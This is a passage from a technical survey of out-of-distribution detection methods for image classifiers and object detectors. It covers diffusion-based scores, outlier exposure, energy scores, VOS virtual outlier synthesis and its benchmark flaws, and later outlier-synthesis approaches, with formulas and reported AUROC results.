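Javid and colleagues proved, for mixtures of Gaussians, that the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the training data as the noise grows, whatever the input. Shoushtari and colleagues say that all eigenvalues approach the noise variance, but for a standard Gaussian the posterior variance is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, which approaches 1. Under either account, very noisy images are of little use for this signal.

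EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.869 over 12 pairs of small-image datasets, compared with 0.817 for DDPM-OOD. But Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels separately for each pair, using a validation set that included OOD images. With one fixed set of levels, the average was 0.834, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 0.700 to 0.448. Fixing the levels had less effect on the near-OOD result. EigenScore still scored 0.869 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with fixed levels, while DDPM-OOD scored 0.618. The leading eigenvalue alone averaged 0.840, so the other two eigenvalues did not improve the average.

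### Speed and curvature of the path to noise

EigenScore needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, asked whether one existing model could serve many ID datasets. Their method, DiffPath, follows the model's differential equation from an image towards noise in ten steps. At each step the network predicts the noise, $\hat\varepsilon(x_t,t)$, and the size of this prediction measures the speed of the path. The change in the prediction from one step to the next approximates part of the path's curvature. The simplest version summarises the curvature in one number:

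$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \lVert \partial_t \hat\varepsilon(x_t,t) \rVert^2} .$$

Like DoSE, DiffPath then fits a density to the values of this number on ID training images and flags rare values, high or low. It needs to check both sides because the theory does not predict whether OOD images will have higher or lower values. Heng and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two distributions equals the accumulated squared difference between their gradients along the noising process. Different distributions must therefore have different gradients, but either distribution could have the larger ones.

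The theorem also assumes the true gradients of both distributions, whereas DiffPath uses one network for both. Heng and colleagues justify this with experiments in which models trained on ImageNet or CelebA turned images from other datasets into approximately Gaussian noise, although some features of the originals occasionally remained visible. With the ImageNet model, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 0.856 using speed and 0.965 using curvature.

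Two different gradients can also have the same length. Flipping the sign of every pixel, with values scaled from −1 to 1, turns the path into its mirror image, which has the same speed and curvature. The one-number version therefore could not tell CIFAR-10 images from their negatives, and its AUROC was 0.500. A six-number version sums the entries, their squares and their cubes, for both speed and curvature. The sums of entries and cubes preserve the sign, and the AUROC rose to 0.994.

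The six-number version averaged 0.931 over 12 pairs with a model trained on CelebA and 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet. Most of the difference came from pairs that included CelebA. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the CelebA model scored 0.897 and the ImageNet model scored 0.502. A single model can therefore work for several datasets, but it helps if the model was trained on one of the two datasets being compared. An untrained network averaged 0.501, so the signal comes from what the model has learned.

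The path may be less informative in newer generators. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) argues that in ordinary flow-matching models, OOD inputs follow straight paths that look just like those of valid data. DiffPath did well in the paper's tests on scientific data, where the six-number version had AUROCs of 0.929 to 0.993, but those tests used diffusion models.

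### The score–curvature ratio

A detector can avoid following the path by examining the density at one or two noise levels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, compute the ratio

$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(x) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p(x)} .$$

The numerator is the squared length of the score, which is the gradient of the log density. The denominator is the total curvature of the log density, which by Miyasawa's identity determines the total posterior variance. For inputs drawn from $p$, the numerator and denominator have the same average. SCOPED relies on the ratio also being close to 1 for most individual in-distribution inputs.

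For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, $T(x)$ is $\lVert x \rVert^2/3072$. This is about 1 for ordinary samples and 0.01 for samples with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the ratio can detect these low-variance samples, which likelihood misses. But it is also exactly 1 for the vector of all ones, so SCOPED misses that vector, as the typicality test does.

One call to the network gives the gradient. The trace can be estimated with a random probe and one Jacobian–vector product, which takes about as much computation as another call. In practice the ratio is not always near 1, so Barkley and colleagues fit a density to its values on ID data, as DiffPath does, and use the negative log density as the OOD score. For images, they do this at an early and an intermediate noise level, chosen using only ID data, and take the larger score.

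With the CelebA model from the DiffPath experiments, SCOPED averaged 0.892 over nine pairs using two network calls and two Jacobian–vector products. DiffPath averaged 0.918 on the same pairs with ten calls, which have to run one after another. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SCOPED scored 0.477, slightly worse than chance. Choosing the best single noise level for each pair with hindsight would have raised that score to 0.768 and the average to 0.944. The ratio can therefore separate the datasets better than SCOPED does, but choosing the noise level this way requires OOD data.

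Barkley and colleagues also tested SCOPED on records of simulated robots, where each input combines a state, an action, the next state and a reward. It perfectly separated records of a humanoid robot standing from records of one walking. For two of three simulated robots, a model trained on the more varied data from a half-trained controller's whole learning history detected OOD data less well than models trained on narrower records. Barkley and colleagues suggest that the varied data includes noisy, inconsistent behaviour that makes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data less clear.

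### Consistency under flips and rotations

If a dataset is as likely to contain an image as its mirror image, an ideal denoiser should treat both alike. Flipping an image, denoising it and flipping the result back should give the same answer as denoising it directly. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, use violations of this rule as a signal. For a transformation $g$ with inverse $g^{-1}$, and the network's gradient estimate $s(x_t,t)$, they compute

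$$R_t(x_t, g) = \lVert g^{-1} s(g\,x_t, t) - s(x_t,t) \rVert^2 .$$

The transformations are horizontal and vertical flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, and one-pixel shifts. GEPC averages the result over these transformations and divides by the squared size of the gradient. It keeps the noise levels at which this ratio varies least relative to its mean across ID images, then uses ID data to calibrate the ratio into an OOD score.

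GEPC assumes that the ID data are roughly symmetric under these transformations, and that the network has learned the symmetry near the ID data but not elsewhere. A Gaussian example in the paper supports only part of this. Under a sign flip, the average inconsistency is $2\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^4$ for a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, while the average squared length of the gradient does not depend on $\mu$. But the example compares two distributions, each with its own gradient, whereas a detector applies one fixed network to every input. If that network had exactly learned the gradient of a Gaussian centred at zero, it would be consistent on every input, however distant. The method therefore depends on the network making errors away from its training data, where training barely constrains it.

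Over the nine pairs used for SCOPED, and again with a model trained on CelebA, GEPC averaged 0.908 with 16 network calls. It scored at least 0.999 on each of the five pairs that included CelebA, but averaged 0.793 on the four pairs without faces, including 0.554 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Much of the overall average therefore reflects how well a model trained on faces can distinguish them from other images.

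GEPC can also show where an image breaks the symmetry. Rouzoumka and colleagues took a model trained on LSUN, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and applied it without retraining to radar images of the sea. The inconsistency was low on open water and concentrated on ships and their wakes. They note that the method may work less well on data with a strong orientation, which would need other transformations.

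### Sensitivity inside the network

EigenScore uses the Jacobian of the denoiser's output. Javid and colleagues argue that later layers can cancel a useful response before it reaches the output. In their two-plane model, the output of an almost optimal denoiser can be less sensitive at OOD inputs than at ID inputs, even when an earlier layer is more sensitive at OOD inputs. Trained networks behaved similarly. In the CIFAR models, images of house numbers raised the sensitivity of intermediate layers but lowered the output's sensitivity or left it almost unchanged.

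Their detector, DUO, therefore measures how the activations of an intermediate layer respond to small changes in the noisy image, rather than the activations themselves. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and a feature copies them, while OOD inputs are uniform between 2 and 2.5 and the feature equals $2(x-2)$. The feature is then uniform between 0 and 1 for both, so its value can't distinguish them. Its squared slope is 1 for ID inputs and 4 for OOD inputs, which separates them perfectly.

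For an image, DUO adds noise and then moves the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards in 32 random directions. The differences in a layer's activations form a matrix with 32 rows, and the sum of its three largest squared singular values is the sensitivity. DUO combines this with the ordinary squared reconstruction error. After standardising both on ID data, to give $z_J$ for sensitivity and $z_R$ for reconstruction, it computes

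$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_R(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_J(x) .$$

The method needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data, a layer, a set of noise levels and a weight $\gamma$. It makes the last three choices from 500 held-out ID images:

- **Layer.** DUO rotates the images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flips them vertically, then picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. It considers layers in the decoder, the half of the network that rebuilds the image.
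- **Noise levels.** From a short list of low and moderate levels, it keeps the three at which sensitivity varies least, relative to its mean, across the unaltered images. Steadier levels get more weight.
- **Weight.** It measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two signals on the unaltered images, and the average shifts $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ that the alterations cause in each, in ID standard deviations. The weight that best separates the altered images is

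$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R + \Delta_J)} .$$

For CIFAR-10, the alterations shifted reconstruction error by 0.439 and sensitivity by 2.629, and the correlation was −0.096. The formula gives $\gamma = 0.206$, so sensitivity gets about four fifths of the weight. For CelebA, $\gamma$ is 0.507. If the formula gives either signal a negative weight, or the alterations are too hard to detect at any weight, DUO uses only the signal with the larger shift.

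Over the same 12 pairs of datasets as EigenScore, DUO averaged 0.897. Reconstruction error alone averaged 0.704 and sensitivity alone 0.856. The two signals fail in different places:

| Training data and OOD data | Reconstruction | Sensitivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
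| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100, CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |

Extra draws of noise raised the average only slightly, to 0.898 with three. Most of the overlap in scores on real data must therefore come from differences between the images, whereas in the two-plane model noise is the only reason points of the same kind score differently.

In another test, with 256-by-256-pixel photographs of human faces as ID data, DUO detected animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.818 for GEPC and 0.532 for EigenScore. It did much worse when the OOD data overlapped with the ID data. Javid and colleagues tested it on short stretches of simulated robot movement, using the learning history of a half-trained controller as ID data. DUO's AUROC was only 0.513 to 0.579 for detecting movements by the half-trained controller itself, which closely resemble part of that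 history.

DUO's choices depend on how well rotated and flipped images stand in for real OOD data. For CIFAR-100, these images shifted sensitivity much more than reconstruction error, so the formula favoured sensitivity, even though reconstruction error was the better signal against CelebA. When Javid and colleagues used one outside dataset, usually CelebA, to help choose DUO's layers and noise levels, its average over the 12 pairs rose to 0.920.

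## VOS: training a classifier on outliers sampled in its feature space

Du and colleagues' VOS, which trains a classifier on artificial feature vectors, builds on a simpler method that uses real images as the outliers.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned a trained classifier on its labelled ID data and a large collection of other images at the same time. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the softmax gives to class $k$ out of $K$, the loss is

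$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big] .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss for an image $x$ with label $y$. The second is smallest when the classifier gives an outlier $x'$ the same probability for every class. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 nats if the probabilities are equal, and 6.22 nats if one class has probability 0.991 and the others have 0.001 each. At test time, the OOD score is minus the largest class probability.

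Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. The average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and from 0.731 to 0.879 with CIFAR-100. The outliers did not have to resemble the OOD test data. For example, training on natural photographs helped a classifier of house numbers detect emojis.

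Training on real outliers also improves detection by likelihood. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, adding a penalty whenever an outlier's log-likelihood was not at least a set margin below an ID image's. The AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758, and against CIFAR-100 from 0.524 to 0.685.

The results depend on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of the training images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Using CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Variety mattered more than quantity, since 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the whole collection.

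Researchers therefore have to assemble a varied collection of outliers, and Salehi and colleagues note that this means scraping, curating or downloading it. Researchers also have to remove everything that belongs to a known class. Whole photographs are awkward outliers for an object detector because a single picture can contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects. Du and colleagues designed VOS to avoid collecting outliers.

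### The energy score

VOS does not use the largest class probability as its score. It starts from the energy, which depends on the classifier's outputs before the softmax, called logits. If $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$, the energy is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)} .$$

The energy is low when at least one logit is large, so it can serve directly as an OOD score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for already trained classifiers.

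The energy keeps information that the softmax discards. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by that number. The logits 5, 1, 0 and the logits 10, 6, 5 both give a largest probability of 0.976, but their energies are −5.02 and −10.02. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, an in-distribution image and an SVHN house number have nearly equal largest probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

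Du and colleagues motivate the energy as a stand-in for likelihood. If $e^{f_k(x)}$ were proportional to the joint density of input $x$ and class $k$, then $-E(x)$ would equal $\log p(x)$ plus a constant. Ordinary classifier training does not make this true, because it fits only the class probabilities, and adding the same function of $x$ to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The support for the energy score is therefore experimental.

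Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) list their results in *energy ood*, the code repository for their paper. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the FPR95 was 51.04% when the score was the largest probability and 33.01% when it was the energy. Outlier exposure reduced the FPR95 to 8.53%, and fine-tuning the energy on real outliers reduced it to 3.32%. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the FPR95s for the four methods were 80.41%, 73.60%, 58.10% and 47.55%, in the same order.

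The fine-tuning adds this loss, as set out in the master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023):

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big] .$$

The hinge loss in "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" penalises in-distribution inputs with energies above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energies below $m_{\text{out}}$. The user has to tune both margins and the weight of the loss.

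### How VOS works

Du and colleagues developed VOS mainly for Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes boxes and then classifies the contents of each. Just before the last layer, the contents of a box have become a feature vector $h$ of 1,024 numbers. During training, VOS repeats these steps:

1. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, adding new ones and dropping the oldest. The queue holds 1,000 vectors per class for PASCAL-VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 labelled categories. It holds only 300 for BDD-100k, where some classes have few objects.
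2. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how vectors vary around their class means.
3. For each class, draw 10,000 vectors from the Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Keep the one with the lowest density as a virtual outlier $v$.
4. Pass $v$ through the classifier's last layer, as if it were the feature vector of a real object, and compute its energy.
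5. Update the network so that virtual outliers get high OOD scores and real training objects get low ones.

The OOD score comes from a small network $\phi$, which takes the energy as its only input:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\phi(E(x))}} .$$

This is the estimated probability that the input is an outlier. The uncertainty loss is the standard logistic loss for telling two groups apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log S(v)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log(1 - S(x))\big] .$$

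A virtual outlier with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 nats to the loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Du and colleagues introduce the loss as a smooth version of counting errors, where an error is an outlier with energy below zero or an ID object with energy above zero. The logistic loss has the right signs, but the counting formula printed in their paper has its inequalities reversed. It counts the correct cases, so minimising it would push the energies of outliers below zero and those of ID objects above zero.

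For object detection, VOS also gives each class a learned weight $w_k$ and uses $-\log \sum_k w_k e^{f_k}$ as the energy, because some classes have far more training objects than others. VOS adds the uncertainty loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the detector's usual losses for classifying objects and placing boxes. A weight of 0.5 made the network much worse at detecting known objects and recognising OOD ones.

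VOS leaves out the uncertainty loss for the first two thirds of training because the features do not yet separate the classes well enough to fit Gaussians to them. At test time, the detector predicts a box, computes the energy and $S(x)$, and compares $S(x)$ with a threshold. This requires neither the Gaussians nor any sampling.

### Where the virtual outliers lie

Du and colleagues describe the virtual outliers as lying near the class boundary. Under their own Gaussian assumption, one can work out how far from the class mean that is. The natural measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

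$$d_k(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu_k)} ,$$

which counts distance in each direction in units of the Gaussian's standard deviation. The lower the density of a draw, the greater its Mahalanobis distance.

Draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell around its mean, as in the typical-set example. With 1,024 features, a typical draw lies about 32.0 from the class mean, and the standard deviation of this distance is only 0.7. The least likely of 10,000 draws lies at about 34.7, only 8% further out, though its log density is about 90 nats below that of a typical draw. With 128 features, the two distances are about 11.3 and 14.0, a difference of 24%.

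The logits differ just as little. Keeping the least likely draw selects for distance from the mean but not for direction, and the last layer reduces the 1,024 features to one logit per class. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the logits of virtual outliers would scatter around their class averages as those of real objects do, only about 8% more widely. The energies of the two groups would overlap heavily, so no function $\phi$ of the energy could separate them well.

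VOS therefore probably benefits from real features not being Gaussian. For example, ReLU outputs are never negative, but a Gaussian sample can have many negative entries. Virtual outliers can thus fall where real features do not occur, even though they are barely further from the mean.

VOS can also suffer when the features aren't Gaussian. Suppose the distances of real features from their class mean had a standard deviation of 10% of their average instead of 2%. About a fifth of ID objects would then lie further from the mean than the virtual outliers. Sharing one covariance across classes causes a similar problem. In a class whose features are 20% more spread out than $\Sigma$ implies, the virtual outliers would be closer to the mean than a typical member. In a class whose features are 20% less spread out, they would be 35% further away than a typical member.

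The covariance estimate may also be poor. For BDD-100k, VOS estimates about 525,000 distinct entries of $\Sigma$ from at most 3,000 feature vectors (300 for each of ten classes). To support the Gaussian assumption, Du and colleagues present a two-dimensional map of features from ten PASCAL-VOC classes, but such a map can't show the shape of a cluster in 1,024 dimensions.

Keeping the ten least likely draws per class instead of only the least likely one lowered the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.743 in a test that used PASCAL-VOC images with added speckle noise as OOD data. The tenth least likely draw is still about 7% further from the class mean than a typical draw, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Keeping more draws also changes how many outliers the network trains on. Some of the variation may be due to chance, because the AUROC in the same series of tests changed irregularly with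 queue size, from 0.802 at 200 vectors to 0.777 at 400 and 0.834 at 1,000.

### Results

Du and colleagues trained object detectors on PASCAL-VOC and BDD-100k. As OOD data they used images from COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs, selected to exclude the known categories. They also trained two image classifiers, WideResNet and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. All the detectors in the table use the same backbone, ResNet-50:

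| Training data and OOD data | Energy: FPR95 | VOS: FPR95 | Energy: AUROC | VOS: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, COCO | 56.89% | 47.53% | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | 58.69% | 51.33% | 0.830 | 0.852 |
| BDD-100k, COCO | 60.06% | 44.27% | 0.775 | 0.869 |
| BDD-100k, OpenImages | 54.97% | 35.54% | 0.796 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10, six datasets (WideResNet) | 33.01% | 24.87% | 0.919 | 0.941 |
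| CIFAR-10, six datasets (DenseNet) | 27.44% | 22.47% | 0.945 | 0.953 |

VOS improved on plain energy in every test and had almost no effect on accuracy for known classes. On PASCAL-VOC, mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure for object detectors, went from 48.7 to 48.9. On BDD-100k, though, VOS was only slightly better than the best earlier method, CSI, which learns features by comparing altered copies of images. CSI had an FPR95 of 47.10% against COCO and 37.06% against OpenImages. VOS's FPR95 was 2.8 and 1.5 percentage points lower, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.7 between runs.

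Du and colleagues also compared VOS, which uses no outside data, with outlier exposure, which used real outliers from OpenImages. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data and COCO as OOD data, VOS came close to outlier exposure, with an AUROC of 0.887 compared with 0.902.

On CIFAR-10, VOS had a much higher FPR95 than fine-tuning on real outliers, at 24.87% compared with 3.32%. Liu, Wang and colleagues published the fine-tuning result, which covers the same six OOD datasets, and they reported the same 33.01% for plain energy.

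An independent test found almost no benefit from VOS in image classification. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and measured the average AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD data. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes:

| ID data | OOD data | Energy | VOS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.960 |
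| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.890 |

The largest gain over plain energy was 0.015, on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, VOS did slightly worse than the largest class probability, which scored 0.880. The datasets and network differ from those of Du and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues excluded LSUN-Resize, one of the original six OOD datasets, because obvious artefacts make its images too easy to detect.

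Outlier exposure was clearly better on near-OOD data. Some of its advantage on CIFAR may come from its outliers, which were ImageNet photographs from classes not used in the test. The near-OOD data included Tiny ImageNet, which also consists of ImageNet photographs. On far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, outlier exposure did worse than plain energy.

### Which parts of VOS matter

To find out whether the method of choosing outliers matters, Du and colleagues kept the rest of the PASCAL-VOC detector the same and tried several alternatives. These are the AUROCs with COCO as OOD data:

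| Source of outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (plain energy) | 0.837 |
| Blends of ID objects | 0.612 to 0.640 |
| Real feature vectors plus Gaussian noise | 0.680 |
| Proposed boxes that contain no labelled object | 0.635 to 0.773 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 0.837 |
| Plain Gaussian noise as feature vectors | 0.860 |
| VOS | 0.887 |

Gaussian noise that ignores where the classes lie provides almost half of VOS's improvement over energy alone. Using the class means and covariance adds another 0.027, compared with a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs of VOS. Several other kinds of outlier made detection much worse than using none. Du and colleagues suggest that empty boxes fail because their features are too similar to those of known objects.

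They also tested the loss. With COCO as OOD data, replacing parts of it gave these results:

| Version | PASCAL-VOC: FPR95 | PASCAL-VOC: precision | BDD-100k: FPR95 | BDD-100k: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (VOS) | 47.53% | 48.9 | 44.27% | 31.3 |
| Squared loss with two margins | 49.75% | 46.5 | 54.29% | 29.5 |
| Equal class weights in the energy | 51.59% | 48.9 | 49.25% | 30.9 |
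| Outliers as an extra class | 65.25% | 47.0 | 52.98% | 30.1 |

"Precision" here means mean average precision on known objects. The squared loss lowered precision on both datasets, and on BDD-100k it also raised the FPR95 by ten percentage points. Treating virtual outliers as an extra class was the worst choice on PASCAL-VOC. Du and colleagues call their logistic loss free of hyperparameters. It has no margins to tune, but VOS still requires choosing the queue size, loss weight, starting point and number of outliers.

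### Flaws in the object-detection benchmark

The benchmark Du and colleagues created for these tests became the standard for detecting OOD objects. It treats every box the detector predicts on the ID test images as ID, and every box on the OOD images as OOD, without checking what is in the box. This works only if the OOD images contain no known objects.

Montoya checked the images and found that many contain known objects. People or parts of people appear in 106 of the OOD images and dining tables in 142, although "person" and "dining table" are PASCAL-VOC classes. Many of the tables had gone unnoticed because the labels named only the food, plates and cutlery on them. If a detector correctly recognises a person in one of these images and gives it a low OOD score, the benchmark counts that score as a mistake. The problem is smaller for BDD-100k, where Montoya removed only 7 of 1,880 COCO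 images and 66 of 1,761 OpenImages images.

The benchmark also excludes any image in which the detector finds nothing, so AUROC and FPR95 describe only the remaining images. For a plain Faster R-CNN trained on BDD-100k, this excluded 59.23% of the OpenImages images and 45.27% of the COCO images. With VOS, the shares were 53.72% and 40.43%. Du and colleagues had noted that VOS increased the number of boxes on OOD images by 25% for BDD-100k. They said their aim was to make sure that an object the detector reports is really ID, not to find unknown objects.

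Montoya removed the images with known objects and sorted those for PASCAL-VOC into near-OOD and far-OOD sets, adding new images to each. On these corrected sets, VOS still had a higher AUROC than plain energy:

| Training data and OOD data | Energy: AUROC | VOS: AUROC | Energy: FPR95 | VOS: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, COCO near | 0.865 | 0.900 | 45.5% | 44.6% |
| PASCAL-VOC, COCO far | 0.823 | 0.891 | 56.2% | 44.9% |
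| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages near | 0.815 | 0.844 | 57.9% | 60.0% |
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages far | 0.818 | 0.860 | 52.6% | 49.1% |
| BDD-100k, COCO | 0.724 | 0.848 | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| BDD-100k, OpenImages | 0.733 | 0.881 | 60.3% | 38.5% |

The overlap with known classes therefore does not explain VOS's advantage over plain energy. But other scores can outperform VOS without retraining the detector. LaRD, which measures how unusual the activations in an intermediate layer are, reached AUROCs of 0.966 and 0.977 on the two BDD-100k tests with a plain Faster R-CNN. LaRD's figures are somewhat inflated because Montoya reported the best of three versions. On the PASCAL-VOC tests, LaRD did much worse than VOS, with AUROCs between 0.686 and 0.738.

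### Objects that the detector never finds

Montoya also used the labels on the OOD images to measure how many unknown objects each method found. An object counted as found if the detector drew a box in the right place and the score flagged it as OOD. On near-OOD images from COCO, plain energy found 24.8% of the unknown objects and VOS found 24.6%. VOS also accepted more of them as known objects, 20.5% compared with 16.0%. On the OpenImages set for BDD-100k, VOS raised the share found from 3.4% to 5.6%. It accepted 0.6% as known objects, so the detector missed nearly 94% of them.

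These shares depend on the detector's confidence threshold for reporting a box, and a lower threshold would let it find more objects. They also depend on the labels, since finding an unlabelled unknown object does not count.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tested VOS on real street scenes with unexpected objects. They trained it on NuImages, a collection of driving images, and compared it with a detector trained only on known classes. For this baseline, they counted every predicted box as a possible unknown object:

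| Test set | Unknown objects | Found by the baseline | Found by VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% | 39.8% |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% | 17.3% |

The baseline has an advantage in this comparison because it doesn't have to distinguish known objects from unknown ones. It also produced 6,772 false detections on RoadAnomaly, compared with 2,359 for VOS. Even so, VOS found only 16 of the 557 objects on RoadObstacle.

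Ilyas and colleagues attribute such misses to the training of object detectors, which treats everything without a label as background, so the network learns not to propose boxes for unfamiliar objects. Virtual outliers are used only at the classification stage, after the detector has proposed its boxes, so they can't train it to propose new ones.

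## Other ways to choose outliers in feature space

VOS draws virtual outliers from the low-density edge of a Gaussian around each class, so the fitted covariance determines how far out they lie and in which directions. Later methods choose the distance, the direction or both differently.

### Too near or too far

Suppose a single feature follows a standard normal distribution for ID data, and a detector flags any value further from zero than some threshold. If the training outliers lie at ±10, any threshold between about 3 and 10 separates them from ID data almost perfectly, so training may produce a threshold that accepts an OOD input at 5. If the outliers lie at ±1, the detector can flag them only by also flagging 32% of ID data. Outliers at ±3 would bring the threshold down to about 3, where the detector would flag only 0.3% of ID data.

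The logistic loss in VOS behaves the same way. An outlier's effect on the network is proportional to $1 - S(v)$, where $S(v)$ is its OOD score, so an outlier that already scores 0.999 has one five-hundredth of the effect of one that scores 0.5. But if an outlier coincides with a real feature vector, the loss pushes the energy at that point both up and down, and raising it lowers the logits of a real object.

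With many features, how unusual a step is also depends on its direction. A one-unit step is ordinary in a direction where a class has a standard deviation of 1, but very unusual where the standard deviation is 0.05.

### Setting the distance

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its method, NPOS, measures how isolated a feature vector is by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the training features. *OVOR* (2024), which applies NPOS to classifiers that learn new classes over time, sets out the sampling rule:

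1. Compute the feature vectors of the training inputs and keep the most isolated ones as boundary points.
2. Draw a set of Gaussian noise vectors and add each of them to each boundary point.
3. Keep the resulting candidates that are most isolated from the training features.

The rule works for a class of any shape, but it requires choosing the strength of the noise. With 128 features, adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each moves a vector by about $11\sigma$. Each outlier starts from an unusual training example, so weak noise would teach the network to reject rare examples of known classes. *OVOR* warns that NPOS can produce outliers that lie among the training samples, with energies very far from the energy level intended for outliers.

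A normalizing flow can also describe a class with a curved shape, and it supplies a density. To generate an outlier, one fits the flow to the feature vectors, draws a latent code from the low-density part of the Gaussian, and runs the flow backwards. In an ordinary flow, a low-density code can still map to a high-density feature vector, because the flow compresses some regions. A flow that preserves volume avoids this because each feature vector has the same density as its code. Lars Doorenbos and colleagues used a volume-preserving network in their 2024 method NCIS, which Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) describe and test in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*. NCIS uses the embeddings of a diffusion model instead of a classifier's features, and trains the classifier on images decoded from the outliers.

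Both approaches need plenty of examples of each class. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VMF-GOS*, worked with versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the commonest class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and describe each class by a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions:

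$$p(z) \propto \exp(\kappa\, \mu^\top z) .$$

Here $\mu$ is the class's mean direction and $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class clusters around it. One number therefore describes the spread, whereas a covariance matrix for 128 features has 8,256 distinct entries.

Let $t = \mu^\top z$ be the cosine of the angle between a feature vector and its class mean. For $d$ features and a large $\kappa$, the quantity $\xi = 2\kappa(1-t)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $d-1$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2(d-1)}$. The method draws $\xi$ uniformly between two and three standard deviations above the mean, converts it to $t = 1 - \xi/2\kappa$, and sets

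$$v = t\,\mu + \sqrt{1-t^2}\; u ,$$

where $u$ is a random unit vector at right angles to $\mu$. With $d = 129$ and $\kappa = 500$, a typical class member lies about 29° from the mean, and the outliers lie between about 33° and 34.5°. The approximation fails for loosely clustered classes. With $\kappa = 40$, the formula would require cosines below −1, which do not exist.

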